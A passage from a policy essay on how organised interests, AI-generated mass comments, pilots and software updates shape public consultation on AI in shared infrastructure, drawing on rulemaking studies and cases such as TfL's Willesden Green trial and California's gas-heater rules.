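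The theory explains routine purchases well, such as San Francisco's bus cameras, which nobody spoke about when the transit board authorised the request for bids. It is much worse at explaining the response to San Diego's plate readers, which drew hundreds of people to a meeting that lasted nearly six hours. People also act out of fear and principle, and campaign groups make it easier for them by doing the research and announcing meeting dates.

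### A stricter test for capture

Firms know things that officials need to know, so a firm that persuades an agency may have improved its decision. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss thought that scholars were too quick to see capture in any industry success. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), they asked anyone alleging capture to say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. They also separated strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where the regulation still does some good. The most important kind for AI is probably corrosive capture, their term for firms making rules weaker than lawmakers intended or the public interest warrants.

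By this standard, a city that buys from the vendor that lobbied hardest has not necessarily been captured, because that vendor may have the best cameras. It is hard to say what the public interest required, since residents disagree about how much privacy they would give up for faster buses. A citizens' panel could supply a rough benchmark. If informed residents wanted the agency to delete footage after a week, and the agency settled on a year after meeting the vendor, a critic would have a fairly strong case about what the public interest required and that the agency departed from it. The critic would still need evidence that the vendor caused the change.

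### Business comments and federal rules

The best evidence on influence comes from federal rulemaking, because agencies publish the comments, the draft and the final text. Yackee and Yackee (2006) compared almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 with the changes agencies then made. Only business comments influenced the final rules, and their influence grew as their share of the comments rose. Business sent 57 per cent of the comments and public interest groups 6 per cent, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

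Businesses might win because they are businesses or because they are rich. To separate the two explanations, Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (2024), in *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*, collected all 264,709 comments on rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law that followed the 2008 crash. They matched 52,672 of the comments to 5,869 organisations whose wealth they could measure. Twelve per cent of commercial banks had commented, compared with 2 per cent of credit unions and 0.2 per cent of ordinary non-profits. Profit mattered even among institutions of the same size. A commercial bank with about $1 billion in assets had a 29 per cent chance of commenting, compared with 12 per cent for a non-profit savings association of that size.

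The study measured a comment's success by counting the words it shared with the final rule, in phrases of at least ten words that were not in the draft. Wealthier companies scored higher, and most of the difference came from the quality of their comments. Each legal citation in a comment was associated with about 14 extra words in the final rule. Campaign donations explained little. The measure cannot prove that comments changed the rule, since the agency and the commenter may both have copied from another source. One of the five highest scores went to Occupy the SEC, a campaign group that got the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, to close a loophole for insider trading by banks' senior employees. This suggests that groups without much money can also influence rules if they can find technical expertise.

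Du, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Comments that Count*, come closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test. They examined more than 6,600 letters on 25 SEC rules on corporate governance. Of the letters from listed companies, 96 per cent favoured giving managers more freedom or less oversight, compared with 8.4 per cent of those from individuals. The SEC was more likely to cite the companies' letters and to make the changes they wanted. When it made a change that favoured managers and cited a company's letter in support, that company's shares fell by about 0.7 per cent over three days, relative to the market. Shares in companies whose letters had not succeeded in this way rose by about as much. Investors apparently thought the managers had gained at shareholders' expense. Share prices provide a benchmark independent of the researchers' opinions, although shareholders' interests may differ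 from the public's.

Other researchers have found less evidence of influence. Carpenter and colleagues report that Steven Rashin examined thousands of comments on SEC rules and found no link between an organisation's resources and the changes it secured. Walters followed every petition asking three federal agencies to make, amend or repeal a rule between 2000 and 2016. Businesses petitioned more than others, but the agencies treated petitioners fairly even-handedly and mostly ignored ambitious requests from anyone. The petitions that succeeded usually asked for small technical updates. Businesses gained most from these updates, but it is hard to call that regulatory capture.

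The studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. A large company can get its wording into a rule without getting the result it wanted, and changing a settled rule by petition is harder than changing a draft by commenting on it.

### Influence before the public is asked

Organised interests seem to gain much of their advantage before the public sees a proposal. For *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog), Downing, Pündrich and Voelcker used a language model to read more than 65,000 letters on 417 SEC rules and compared each writer's position with the text at each stage. Firms agreed with the SEC's draft 64 per cent of the time, and small investors 39 per cent. After controlling for the question at issue, firms were 7.9 percentage points more likely than the average writer to agree with the draft, but only 1.2 points more likely to agree with the provisions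 that the SEC finally adopted. Small investors did better at stopping provisions, and were about 7 points more likely than average to agree with the outcome when the SEC dropped one. The researchers do not claim that these results prove capture, because an agency may side with one group for good reasons.

Meetings are one likely explanation. Before regulators proposed the Volcker Rule, which limits banks' trading on their own account, they held about 450 meetings on it with outsiders. Kimberly Krawiec, a law professor, found that 93.1 per cent were with financial institutions or their representatives, according to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work. Libgober (2023) studied how lobbying affected companies' share prices. Firms that met regulators and firms that sent comments both did well, but only those that held meetings gained relative to their most similar competitors.

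Vendors can influence an AI infrastructure project before the agency asks for bids. A vendor that demonstrates its cameras to transit staff can shape how they see the problem, and public consultation on the resulting bid document starts from that view. Agencies have good reasons to talk to vendors, since staff need to know what the products can do. But residents who might have preferred more parking officers have nobody presenting that option to the agency.

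### Industry influence on AI policy

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how companies influence it. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems officials take up and how they think about them, and 13 mentioned open advocacy. Ten mentioned influence over academics, such as through research funding. The experts worried mainly that company influence would lead to weak regulation or none. The impressions of 17 people cannot show how often companies succeed, but they fit the evidence from finance, where much of the influence also comes before anyone writes a comment.

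Firms do not usually outnumber everyone else in AI consultations. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) sorted the responses to three consultations, including a 2024 American one on AI models that anyone can download and modify and a 2023 Australian one on responsible AI in general.

| Who responded | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 241 | 161 |
| Firms | 30 | 106 |
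| Universities and research bodies | 25 | 66 |
| Non-profits and charities | 17 | 65 |
| Trade associations | 9 | 30 |
| Government bodies | 0 | 5 |
| Other | 4 | 14 |
| Total published | 326 | 447 |

In Colombia's consultation, academics sent 42 of the 73 responses, the private sector 18 and private individuals one. All three governments heard from a tiny part of the population, and Aaronson and Moreno found little sign that officials had used what people told them. Australia also held roundtables, three of them with a minister, but published no details of who attended. People outside the government can therefore count the firms' written submissions but can't tell how many people represented firms at the roundtables.

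When the Canadian government drew up an AI strategy in October 2025, it appointed a task force and gave the public 30 days to respond to a survey. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association called the task force heavily skewed towards industry and said the survey emphasised economic benefits over harms. More than 160 organisations and experts signed a letter of protest, and campaigners ran a "People's Consultation" until March 2026. The campaigners are organised interests too, and their consultation presumably drew people who already shared their doubts.

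Researchers have studied vendors' influence on local purchases much less. One tactic is the free trial. In 2017 Axon, a large maker of police body cameras, offered American police forces its cameras free for a year. A council has no vote on a free trial unless the law covers gifts as well as contracts, as the ACLU wanted Atlanta's law to do. By the time the vendor starts charging, officers have built their routines around the product. Vendors also hold information that reviewers need. San Diego's privacy board had to assess plate readers before it knew that Flock would run the database, and in a purchase like San Francisco's, the agency scores bidders on performance figures they supply themselves.

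### Fake and mass-produced comments

A group that cannot write a persuasive technical comment can try to make its position look popular instead. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. The proposal drew more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake.

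Broadband companies paid for a campaign to generate support for repealing the US Federal Communications Commission's net neutrality rules. Marketing firms promised to collect the names of people who agreed, often by offering gift cards or prize draws, but mostly faked the consent. The campaign produced more than 8.5 million fake comments. A 19-year-old college student used software that made up names to submit more than 7.7 million comments against repeal. The commission repealed the rules in December 2017.

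It has become easier to produce letters that do not look alike. In 2025 southern California's South Coast Air Quality Management District was considering fees on new gas heaters, starting at $50 or $100 each. It expected the rules to prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths. The board usually received fewer than ten comments on an item, but it received more than 20,000 opposing these rules, and in June it rejected them by seven votes to five. The Los Angeles Times later traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered advocacy. Its article is available from GovTech as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

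In *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, Takemura reports that the district's staff wrote to 172 of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three of those said they knew nothing about the comments. One comment thanked the agency's chief executive for opposing a rule that his agency had written. Five replies are far too few to estimate what share of the 20,000 comments were false. It is also uncertain whether AI wrote any of them. CiviClick sells AI tools but denies using them in this campaign.

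Matt Klink, the consultant who hired CiviClick, said that the platform made "the ultimate difference", but he sells such campaigns and has a commercial interest in that claim. Unnamed people inside the agency also told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote. But the board was under other pressure too. Klink said that almost 40 local governments opposed the rules. About 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about costs, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. The margin was only two votes, so the emails could have changed the result, but nobody can show that they did.

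Similar cases have followed elsewhere. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a software company that uses AI sent at least 85 letters against a rule on gas water heaters, and the regulator's staff then recommended a year's delay (Green, 2026, *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*). In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and found that the constituents named as senders had never sent them. In March 2026, 22 elected officials in California asked prosecutors to investigate the two Californian campaigns, in a letter sent by the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the heater rules (Sierra Club, 2026, *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*). These disputes all concerned energy, but organised interests could use the same tactic on any transit board or city council with a public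 inbox.

### Whether volume changes decisions

Federal agencies mostly say they ignore how many comments they receive. The law requires them to decide on evidence and reasons, so a million identical letters should count no more than one. Research largely supports this. In *Policy Influence*, Judge-Lord examined a random sample of federal rules and found little evidence that public pressure campaigns directly helped the groups behind them to win. Campaigns could also help indirectly by drawing in members of Congress, since coalitions with more members on their side were more successful. But those members sided disproportionately with business-led coalitions, while public interest groups ran most of the campaigns.

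Judge-Lord also describes a study of 22 Environmental Protection Agency rules and 1,049 mass campaigns aimed at them. The agency referred to organisations' detailed comments more often than to form letters, and its changes matched the detailed comments better. Holm and Goodwin (2025) note in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* that individuals send huge numbers of comments with little new in them, while organised interests send enormous documents that seem intended to fill the record for a later lawsuit.

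Local boards work differently from federal agencies. Their members are elected or appointed by politicians, do not have to answer comments in writing, and may reasonably take a full inbox as a sign of public feeling. A board that usually receives five emails has no way to interpret 20,000. So although the federal evidence is reassuring, it probably understates the risk for AI in shared infrastructure, where a transit board, council or state commission usually makes the decision.

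### Using AI to sort the comments

Governments have started using AI to analyse consultation responses. The British government has built a tool, Consult, that groups responses by theme, and the Dutch government has been testing a prototype, ConsultationAI, according to the OECD. Canada used AI to analyse responses to its strategy survey. In 2025 British officials tried Consult on about 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures and compared its results with those of people who had read the same responses. The themes matched closely, though the people and the software sometimes put the same response under different themes.

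Average accuracy is the wrong measure of comment-sorting tools for some purposes. A tool that sorts 95 per cent of comments correctly will misfile 1,000 out of 20,000. Those errors hardly affect a count of how many people mentioned cost, but they matter a great deal if one of the misfiled comments comes from an engineer who has noticed that the cameras misread a certain kind of licence plate. A single good objection can oblige a federal agency to change its rule or explain why it won't. Agencies should test these tools on unusual comments as well as typical ones, and publish the results.

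Counting comments by theme also rewards groups that mass-produce them. Officials could spot the old form letters because they were identical. Software like CiviClick's can produce custom letters, which a tool that groups comments by meaning would count as thousands of separate people with the same concern. Former federal officials have warned that courts may overturn decisions that agencies reach with the help of AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). An agency that must consider the comments would find it hard to defend a process in which nobody had read them. The OECD recommends telling people when AI will process their responses and keeping ways to take part without a computer.

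### Campaign groups and unions

Campaign groups and unions also have staff, money and narrow aims. New York's taxi industry and unions helped keep Waymo's driverless cars out of the city, although the corrected Hunter College study found that they had far fewer serious crashes than the city's taxis and ride-hailing cars. Drivers have a legitimate interest in their jobs, and nobody else would have raised it as forcefully. But passengers who might have preferred a safer ride, or who are blind and tired of drivers cancelling on them, had no union to represent them. Olson's reasoning applies to them as it does to people who overpay for cameras.

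Organised groups have sometimes done what scattered individuals could not. EPIC forced the government to consult on body scanners, and Legal Aid of Arkansas won back home-care hours for people too ill to fight alone. Judge-Lord's *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking* examines a random sample of 182 rulemakings and finds that community groups from polluted areas and tribal governments were among the least likely to get what they asked for, but that agencies were more likely to change course when public interest law organisations raised the same concerns. Historians of American policy also credit advocacy groups with many major changes, even though business groups greatly outnumber them (Sunlight Foundation, *Who has a say in Washington*, 2014).

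A reasonable way to judge a group's demand is to ask who would benefit if the group won. When EPIC won, every passenger gained a right to comment, including those who liked the scanners. When a taxi union wins a ban, its members gain and other people may be worse off. A safeguard is also less likely to be a private favour if a drivers' union, a disability group and a privacy group all ask for it. Maraam Dwidar, a political scientist, found that agencies respond more to coalitions of different kinds of organisation, as she explained in an interview for Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*.

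### Consumer advocates

Utility regulation has the best-developed counterweight to organised interests. Most American states have a consumer advocate, a public office whose lawyers and economists represent households when a utility asks to raise its prices. In Washington State, where Avista has its headquarters, a unit of the attorney general's office does this. The advocate avoids Olson's free-rider problem because every household must pay a small amount to fund it.

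In *The Impact of Consumer Advocates on Regulatory Policy in the Electric Utility Sector* (2014), Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller compared electricity regulators' decisions in states with and without a consumer advocate. Regulators tended to allow utilities lower profits in states with an advocate. States that create such an office may already be friendlier to consumers, so the office probably does not explain all of the difference. Still, it gives decision-makers detailed, expert arguments, and the evidence suggests that this is where influence lies.

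A utility consumer advocate's job is mainly to keep bills down, which doesn't cover some disputes about AI. Software that reads smart meters might save money but also let a utility's employees see when somebody gets up in the night. An advocate could support it for the savings and have no mandate to raise the privacy problem. Transit riders and benefit claimants usually have no such advocate. For a small fraction of the price of San Francisco's cameras, a city could assign one lawyer or analyst to question AI purchases on residents' behalf, with a right to see the vendor's test results.

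### Paying groups to take part

California's utility commission can order a utility to pay outside groups for their work in a case. A group has to show that taking part would cause it financial hardship and that it made a substantial contribution to the decision. The utility recovers the money from its customers. Carpenter and colleagues suggest a similar approach. They found that expertise explained much of the advantage of wealth, so help with technical and legal work might reduce that advantage.

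The payment comes after the decision, so a group needs savings or lawyers willing to wait for their fees. The commission also judges whether a group's contribution was substantial, which might discourage groups from displeasing it. An established consumer organisation can cope with both problems more easily than a tenants' association that has just heard about a camera. For AI systems, a small advance grant for an independent expert would probably help newcomers more.

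### Identity checks

South Coast's staff tried to detect fake comments by checking identities after the letters had arrived, but 167 of the 172 people they contacted did not answer. Asking each sender to confirm an email address or phone number before the comment counts would work better, and the agency has considered a secure portal. This would not have stopped every fake comment in the net neutrality case, because the marketing firms had real people's details, but it would have made submitting millions of them much more expensive.

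Identity checks can also drive away real people. In the American AI consultation, 81 of the 241 individual respondents were anonymous. An immigrant who fears licence plate readers has good reason not to give the city a name and address. An agency could verify a sender privately and publish the comment without the name, though this may not reassure people who distrust the agency.

Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information, who hears appeals from people refused environmental records, stopped accepting appeals by email in 2026 after receiving long, error-filled ones written with AI. Appellants must now use a web form or the post. Officials doubted that the form would stop people from pasting in AI text, and one worried about people who are not "tech savvy", according to TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026). The €50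 appeal fee presumably deters most automated appeals, but charging for comments would defeat the purpose of a public consultation. Using AI to write a comment is also no sign of bad faith, since it may be the only way someone with poor English can write a clear one.

### Disclosing who paid

Identity checks cannot catch a real person who lends their name to a letter that a company paid for, but disclosure sometimes can. In the Bay Area, lobbying records showed that the oil company Chevron had given about $150,000 to the Bay Area Council, the business group behind the letters, in the quarter when it campaigned against the rules. The council did not answer questions about what the money was for. In southern California, the public still does not know who paid for the 20,000 emails. Klink is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the local gas utility, which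 opposed the rules, but that does not show that the utility paid.

California requires automated accounts to reveal that they are bots when they try to influence people politically, but the law does not cover a company that sends emails in residents' names. A rule requiring any firm that submits comments in bulk to state who hired it would let agencies read those comments as part of the client's campaign. It would have little effect on campaign groups that send form letters openly.

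Meeting records would show even more, because much of the influence seems to come before a proposal. Krawiec could count the bankers' meetings on the Volcker Rule only because the regulators had kept logs. A transit agency could publish similar logs for the months before it asks for bids, when vendors have the most to gain from meetings and there is nothing yet for residents to read.

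## Pilots, software updates and new uses after approval

A vendor can change the software on every bus camera in a city overnight without changing how the cameras look. When a council approves a bridge, by contrast, it knows roughly what residents will get. The city might later add a toll, but changing the structure would take months of visible work.

An AI system's behaviour can change when the vendor installs a new model or when conditions no longer match the data the system was trained on. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) note in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* that updates can make a system more accurate but can also confuse users about why it treats similar cases differently. The vendor may also add features, and the agency may share the system's data more widely or use it for a new purpose, as San Diego's police did with footage from streetlight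 cameras bought to monitor traffic and parking.

Agencies can deploy other systems without any approval that residents could influence. They can run a pilot, accept a free trial, buy a system priced below the threshold for formal rules, switch on a feature under an existing contract, or claim an emergency.

### The federal exemption for pilots

There is a reasonable case for letting agencies try a system before they consult, because people can judge it better once it has produced some results. M-25-21, the 2025 White House memo on federal agencies' use of AI, therefore exempts pilots from its safeguards, including the impact assessment and the option for the public to give feedback. OMB set four conditions:

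- the pilot has a limited scale and duration
- the agency's chief AI officer has certified that it may go forward, and the agency tracks the certification centrally
- when possible, people who may interact with the AI can opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed decision
- the agency applies the safeguards where practicable

OMB set no numerical limits for a "limited" pilot, so a two-week test at one airport and a two-year test at twenty might both qualify. The officer who certifies the pilot is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency. Opting out is often impossible in shared infrastructure, in which case the opt-out condition does not apply.

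The Biden administration's memo had no such exemption, according to *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026), an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists. Langevin expects agencies to use their new discretion unevenly because some chief AI officers have technical expertise and their own staff, while others do the job alongside unrelated duties.

### The trial at Willesden Green

The memo does not bind Transport for London (TfL), which runs the London Underground, but TfL's trial at Willesden Green station shows how extensive a pilot can be. From October 2022 to the end of September 2023, software from its technology partner Virgin Media O2 analysed live pictures from the station's existing security cameras, which were about 20 years old. Staff had chosen 11 uses from 77 possibilities. *Smart Stations*, TfL's internal review, gives the results.

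| What the software looked for | Alerts | What TfL found |
|---|---|---|
| Fare evasion | Over 26,000 | Early alerts included parents passing through the gates with children |
| People in closed areas or beyond the platform ends | Just over 7,000 | Some were train drivers doing their jobs |
| People who might be in danger or distress | Over 4,500 | Staff acknowledged 36% |
| Unfolded bikes and e-scooters | 644 | The software confused e-scooters with children's scooters, so TfL switched this off |
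| People stuck at the gates or stairs | 127 | Staff could go to help |
| Unattended items | 76 | Some led staff to investigate |
| Raised arms, a substitute for detecting aggression | 66 | No reported violence against staff |
| Wheelchairs | 59 | The station has no lift |
| Weapons | 6 | No reported incidents |

The software issued more than 44,000 alerts, including some that TfL set off deliberately to test it. The six weapons alerts presumably came from tests in which a police officer carried a machete and a handgun through the closed station. The alerts for danger or distress included 2,194 for people who stood beyond the yellow line for more than 30 seconds and 1,953 for people who sat on a bench for more than ten minutes. TfL based some of these time limits on earlier suicide attempts.

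The system prompted staff to make many more announcements asking people to step back from the platform edge, and it detected several passengers who had fallen. But it also annoyed staff by reporting litter such as newspapers and paper cups, until TfL turned off the litter alerts.

At the start, TfL promised to blur every face, delete images after 14 days and do no facial recognition. Near the end of the planned six months, its steering group extended the trial for another six and focused it on persistent fare evaders. TfL approved showing the faces of people suspected of evading fares. The new requirements also included linking incidents involving the same person and keeping repeat offenders' images for longer than 14 days. TfL involved its lawyers and privacy staff and updated its data protection assessment. The change achieved little, because station staff filed too few reports to build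 a case against anyone.

TfL consulted its own staff carefully. Its team briefed more than 20 supervisors face to face and gave the unions regular updates. It agreed with the unions that using the system would be voluntary and that fare evasion alerts would not go to station staff, who might face violence if they intervened. It also ruled out using the system to discipline staff. Passengers had nobody to negotiate for them. The only notices to passengers that TfL mentions in the review were about the tests, though it may also have put up signs about the cameras.

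The public learned about the trial mainly from the press. Lydall's Evening Standard article, *AI trials on Tube to tackle the £130m scourge of fare dodging*, revealed the trial and TfL's plan to expand it. Time Out (2023) covered it on 5 December, two months after it ended. According to O'Malley's *Test tube*, Freedom of Information requests brought out the details and also revealed a trial of queue-counting cameras that ran for just under two weeks at Blackhorse Road station in 2019.

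TfL told O'Malley that any roll-out beyond a pilot would depend on "a full consultation with local communities and other relevant stakeholders". It also said it was considering a second phase of the trial, which the promise did not cover. An agency that consults only after its pilots end can avoid consulting by continuing to run pilots.

TfL had handled an earlier pilot better. After using Wi-Fi data to study how people moved around the Underground, it published its findings, so people could discuss actual results before TfL decided whether to collect the data permanently. It was working with the privacy regulator, privacy campaigners and consumer groups on how it might do so, according to TfL's *Pilot shows how WiFi data can improve Tube journeys* (2017).

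### London's later trials

TfL has since tried AI at Custom House station on the Docklands Light Railway, where software checks camera footage for objects on the track. In January 2025 TfL hoped to begin similar trials elsewhere later that year, according to the BBC's *TfL aims to use more AI to improve platform safety*. Software that looks for objects on rails is much less of a privacy problem than software that looks for people.

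On 11 February 2026 the British Transport Police, who police the railways, began a six-month pilot of live facial recognition at London Bridge station. According to City AM's *Facial recognition trial at London Bridge flags children in early tests*, the cameras compare every face in a "recognition zone" with a watchlist, and an officer reviews any match before deciding whether to act. The police put up signs and left other routes open, so passengers had more notice and more choice than at Willesden Green.

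By late June the cameras had scanned more than 330,000 faces and produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The campaign group opposes the technology, but it was citing police figures. The software may not have failed, since perhaps nobody on the watchlist walked past. In August the police and TfL were nevertheless extending the trial to Underground stations, beginning with Victoria, according to the OECD's *Live Facial Recognition Trial Raises Privacy Concerns at London Tube Stations* (2026). The pilot was a weak test if they would have expanded it whatever the result.

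### Free tools and small purchases

For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees who handled technology purchases or oversight in seven American cities. Formal purchases followed much the same steps as San Francisco's, from a request for proposals to a contract. One city had ten employees score each bidder from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project team's qualifications. Some city councils must approve every contract, but by then staff have chosen the problem, the criteria and the vendor. Other cities can buy without a council vote. The public may therefore have no chance to comment, or get one only after staff have made the key choices.

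Johnson and colleagues concluded that most AI does not go through this process. Employees use free services, pay for cheap ones with a government purchasing card, accept donations or "piggyback" on a contract that another government has negotiated. Price is a poor guide to the risk of AI, but cities set price thresholds on the theory that expensive purchases are the risky ones. Palantir gave New Orleans its predictive policing software free. In one of the cities, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its maker.

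The researchers found the seven cities through their own contacts, the cities were larger than most, and the interviews ended in June 2024. The claim about "most" AI rests on what employees said rather than on a count of purchases. But one technology manager plausibly complained that his department often couldn't see what other departments had bought until afterwards, and the public can hardly comment on a system that the city's own technology staff don't know about.

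Three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review, which could cover free tools as well as expensive ones. It worked best where all purchases already went through one system. A council could use the review's list of systems to choose which ones need a hearing, since a review by staff is not itself public participation. Lowering the price threshold for all purchases would be simpler, but the council would then have to look at many subscriptions to harmless software.

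### New features and emergencies

Vendors also add AI to products that cities already use. Johnson and colleagues heard of vendors that refused to let cities opt out of new AI features, and six of the 19 employees described struggling to disable features built into software their city needed. One city stopped paying for the video-call service Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. A city would have more trouble replacing the software that runs its traffic lights than replacing Zoom.

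When a vendor adds a feature, there is no new purchase to prompt a review. If San Francisco's camera supplier offered an update that also detected people cycling on the pavement, the buses, the contract and perhaps the price would stay the same. An ordinance like Oakland's would probably require a new vote because the purpose had changed, but ordinary purchasing rules probably would not.

Emergencies are a more defensible reason to skip consultation. A water company under attack by hackers can't wait 30 days for comments on software that detects intruders. But the system may stay after the emergency ends, as a campaigner warned in Detroit. M-25-21's waivers for critical operations carry the same risk. OMB requires the chief AI officer to recertify each waiver every year and reassess it if the conditions or context of use change significantly, but doesn't limit the number of renewals.

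Oakland's seven-day limit on emergency equipment seems better, because the equipment goes back unless somebody acts. An exception should also exclude emergencies that the agency causes by failing to consult, as Arkansas's benefits department did when it rushed out its home-care formula.

### A trigger for asking again

Washington State's facial recognition law and several city ordinances require a new review when an agency wants to use a system for a new purpose. Other changes can matter as much, but a rule that uses a phrase such as "significant modification" lets the agency decide which ones do. A more precise rule might read as follows.

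The agency must publish a notice, take comments for 30 days and obtain a new vote before it:

- uses the system for a purpose that the approval does not list
- identifies people, or keeps data about them, in a way that the approval ruled out
- gives another organisation access to the data
- increases the number of cameras, vehicles or sites by more than a quarter
- keeps an update for more than 60 days if the share of alerts that staff reject as wrong has risen more than five percentage points above its level at approval

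The agency must measure each change against the system as approved, not the latest version. It may install an urgent security fix immediately if it publishes a notice within seven days.

Most of this rule is easy to apply, because officials know when they are about to share data or add cameras. If the rule had applied at Willesden Green, TfL would have needed a vote before it showed the faces of suspected fare evaders. San Francisco would need a vote to expand from 212 vehicles to its whole fleet.

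Suppose San Francisco's officers reject 20 of every 120 clips (16.7 per cent) when the cameras are approved and 40 of every 140 (28.6 per cent) after an update. The rejection rate has risen by almost 12 points, which is over the limit, so the agency would have to go back to an earlier version or ask for a vote. The rise is measured against the approved system because, if each update were compared only with the version before it, five updates that each added two points would raise the rate by ten points without breaching the limit.

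This limit works only where people check the alerts. At Willesden Green the system closed about 25,000 of the 44,000 alerts automatically, most of them for fare evasion, so there would have been few rejections to count. The limit would also miss an update that made the software better at catching people. After TfL retrained its software on cases it had missed, the system produced far more fare evasion alerts. Residents may well care more about a system that accurately flags many more people than about one that makes slightly more mistakes. A council could require the agency to publish monthly alert totals, then decide whether a rise deserves a hearing.

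A fix that reduces errors would need no vote. For example, TfL could still have set its software to ignore anyone shorter than the ticket gate, which is how it stopped the software from reporting children. An agency might split a large change into smaller ones to stay under the limits, or describe a new purpose as an old one, so residents or a review board should be able to ask the council to rule on a disputed case.

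### Expiry dates and renewal votes

Mushkani argues that cities should commission AI systems, evaluate them and periodically recommission them, as they do with streets. An expiry date is the simplest way to make that happen. Under an annual review like Oakland's, a system can keep running when the report is late. With an expiry date, the agency loses permission to use the system unless the council votes to renew it, so delay hurts the agency rather than the public.

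The method suits San Francisco's bus cameras well because the board could require a public vote before it considers each one-year extension of their contract. The vote should come perhaps nine months before the contract ends, while the agency still has time to find another supplier or return to manual review.

Letting approvals expire works badly for some systems. When a judge stopped Arkansas from using its home-care formula, applications piled up. A benefits office or water company needs a tested fallback before it can credibly threaten to switch a system off. Councils also have limited time, and most renewals will probably be as uncontroversial as those in San Diego's 2025 review. A council could pass uncontested renewals in a single vote, as long as any member, or a set number of residents, could remove an item for separate debate.

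### What contracts can and can't do

A contract can prevent some of these changes. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* sets out minimum clauses for AI in public space. The contract should list intended and forbidden uses, require logs of updates, give the city a right to independent audits, and state when the city will pause the system or return to an earlier version. Expanding the system's scope should require new authorisation, and the contract should include a plan for shutting the system down and disposing of its data. Abbasi and colleagues would add an approval process for model updates and guarantees that critical functions will behave consistently. They have not tested these conceptual proposals in a real purchase.

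A city also needs enough leverage to get these terms. Johnson and colleagues heard many accounts of vendors refusing to amend contracts or provide basic information, often claiming it was proprietary. The cities generally had to sign before they could use the system, and three employees regretted the terms once harms appeared. One IT director walked away when a vendor withheld its performance figures, because city policy required an AI review before purchase. Free tools and piggyback contracts usually come on the vendor's terms, so a model clause does not cover them. Cities that buy the same product could bargain together. The GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments, already publishes a standard vendor agreement, though most cities in the study planned to adopt only parts of it.

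Some contracts could also require the vendor to involve the public, for example by holding community workshops, as Saxena and colleagues suggest. They cite Amsterdam's procurement strategy, under which vendors must show how they will engage residents throughout a project. As of 2025, Amsterdam was still working out how to evaluate this. A vendor has an interest in the result of a consultation on its own product, so the city should run the consultation and have the vendor pay for it and answer questions.

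Bans on particular uses should be written into law as well as into the contract. The city and the vendor can amend a contract whenever both want to, and residents usually can't enforce it. If San Diego's streetlight contract had banned police use, the city and the vendor could still have dropped the ban when the police discovered the cameras. Oakland's ban on facial recognition is harder to remove because the council would have to change the ordinance in public.

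### Limits on pilots

London's self-driving taxi pilot has clear limits. In 2026 Transport for London (TfL) approved a one-year trial of up to 15 vehicles by Uber and the British firm Wayve, which said they would start with a licensed driver at the wheel. The London Assembly's elected transport committee had spent months questioning experts, operators and the taxi trade, and said it did not expect TfL to allow fully driverless operation at that stage. The committee could not veto the trial, but its questions were public before the taxis started.

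A cap on the length of pilots needs a specific number, since Los Angeles's transit agency called a 63-month contract for bus cameras a pilot. No single length suits every system. BART's 60 days are probably enough to find out how often a camera misreads a bus lane. TfL ran out of time in its year-long trial at Willesden Green station, partly because it had changed what it was testing. Longer pilots do not help much with rare events. The station had no reported weapons incidents during the trial, so TfL learned how its software responded to a police officer holding a machete but not how it would respond to a real attack.

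An agency could reasonably run a six-month pilot at no more than two sites, with signs at the entrances and a published statement of what result would count as failure. Any extension, new site or new purpose would need a vote. The agency would publish the results, including the errors, and take public comments before using the system further.

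## What participation costs and whether it improves decisions

An agency that must hold a vote before it extends a pilot has to write papers, run meetings and read replies, while the people who would benefit from the system wait. Opponents of compulsory consultation think the work and delay are too great, while supporters think better decisions justify them. The best measurements of these burdens come from federal rules and highways, so applying them to software requires some care.

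### How long American rules take

Since about 1990, American legal scholars have argued that federal rulemaking has "ossified". They mean that courts, Congress and the White House have added so many requirements to the notice-and-comment process that agencies take years to make a rule, or avoid making one. In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) checked this claim against the records of the Department of the Interior, which manages federal land and wildlife. They compared rules the department proposed up to 1975 with rules it proposed from 1976 to 1990, when the process had supposedly ossified.

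| | Proposed 1950–1975 | Proposed 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Final within about 200 days | 80% | 40% |
| Final within a year | 90% | 65% |
| Proposals that became final rules | Nearly 89% | Nearly 88% |
| Average length of a National Park Service proposal | 1,161 words | 3,206 words |
| Average length of a National Park Service final rule | 849 words | 4,014 words |

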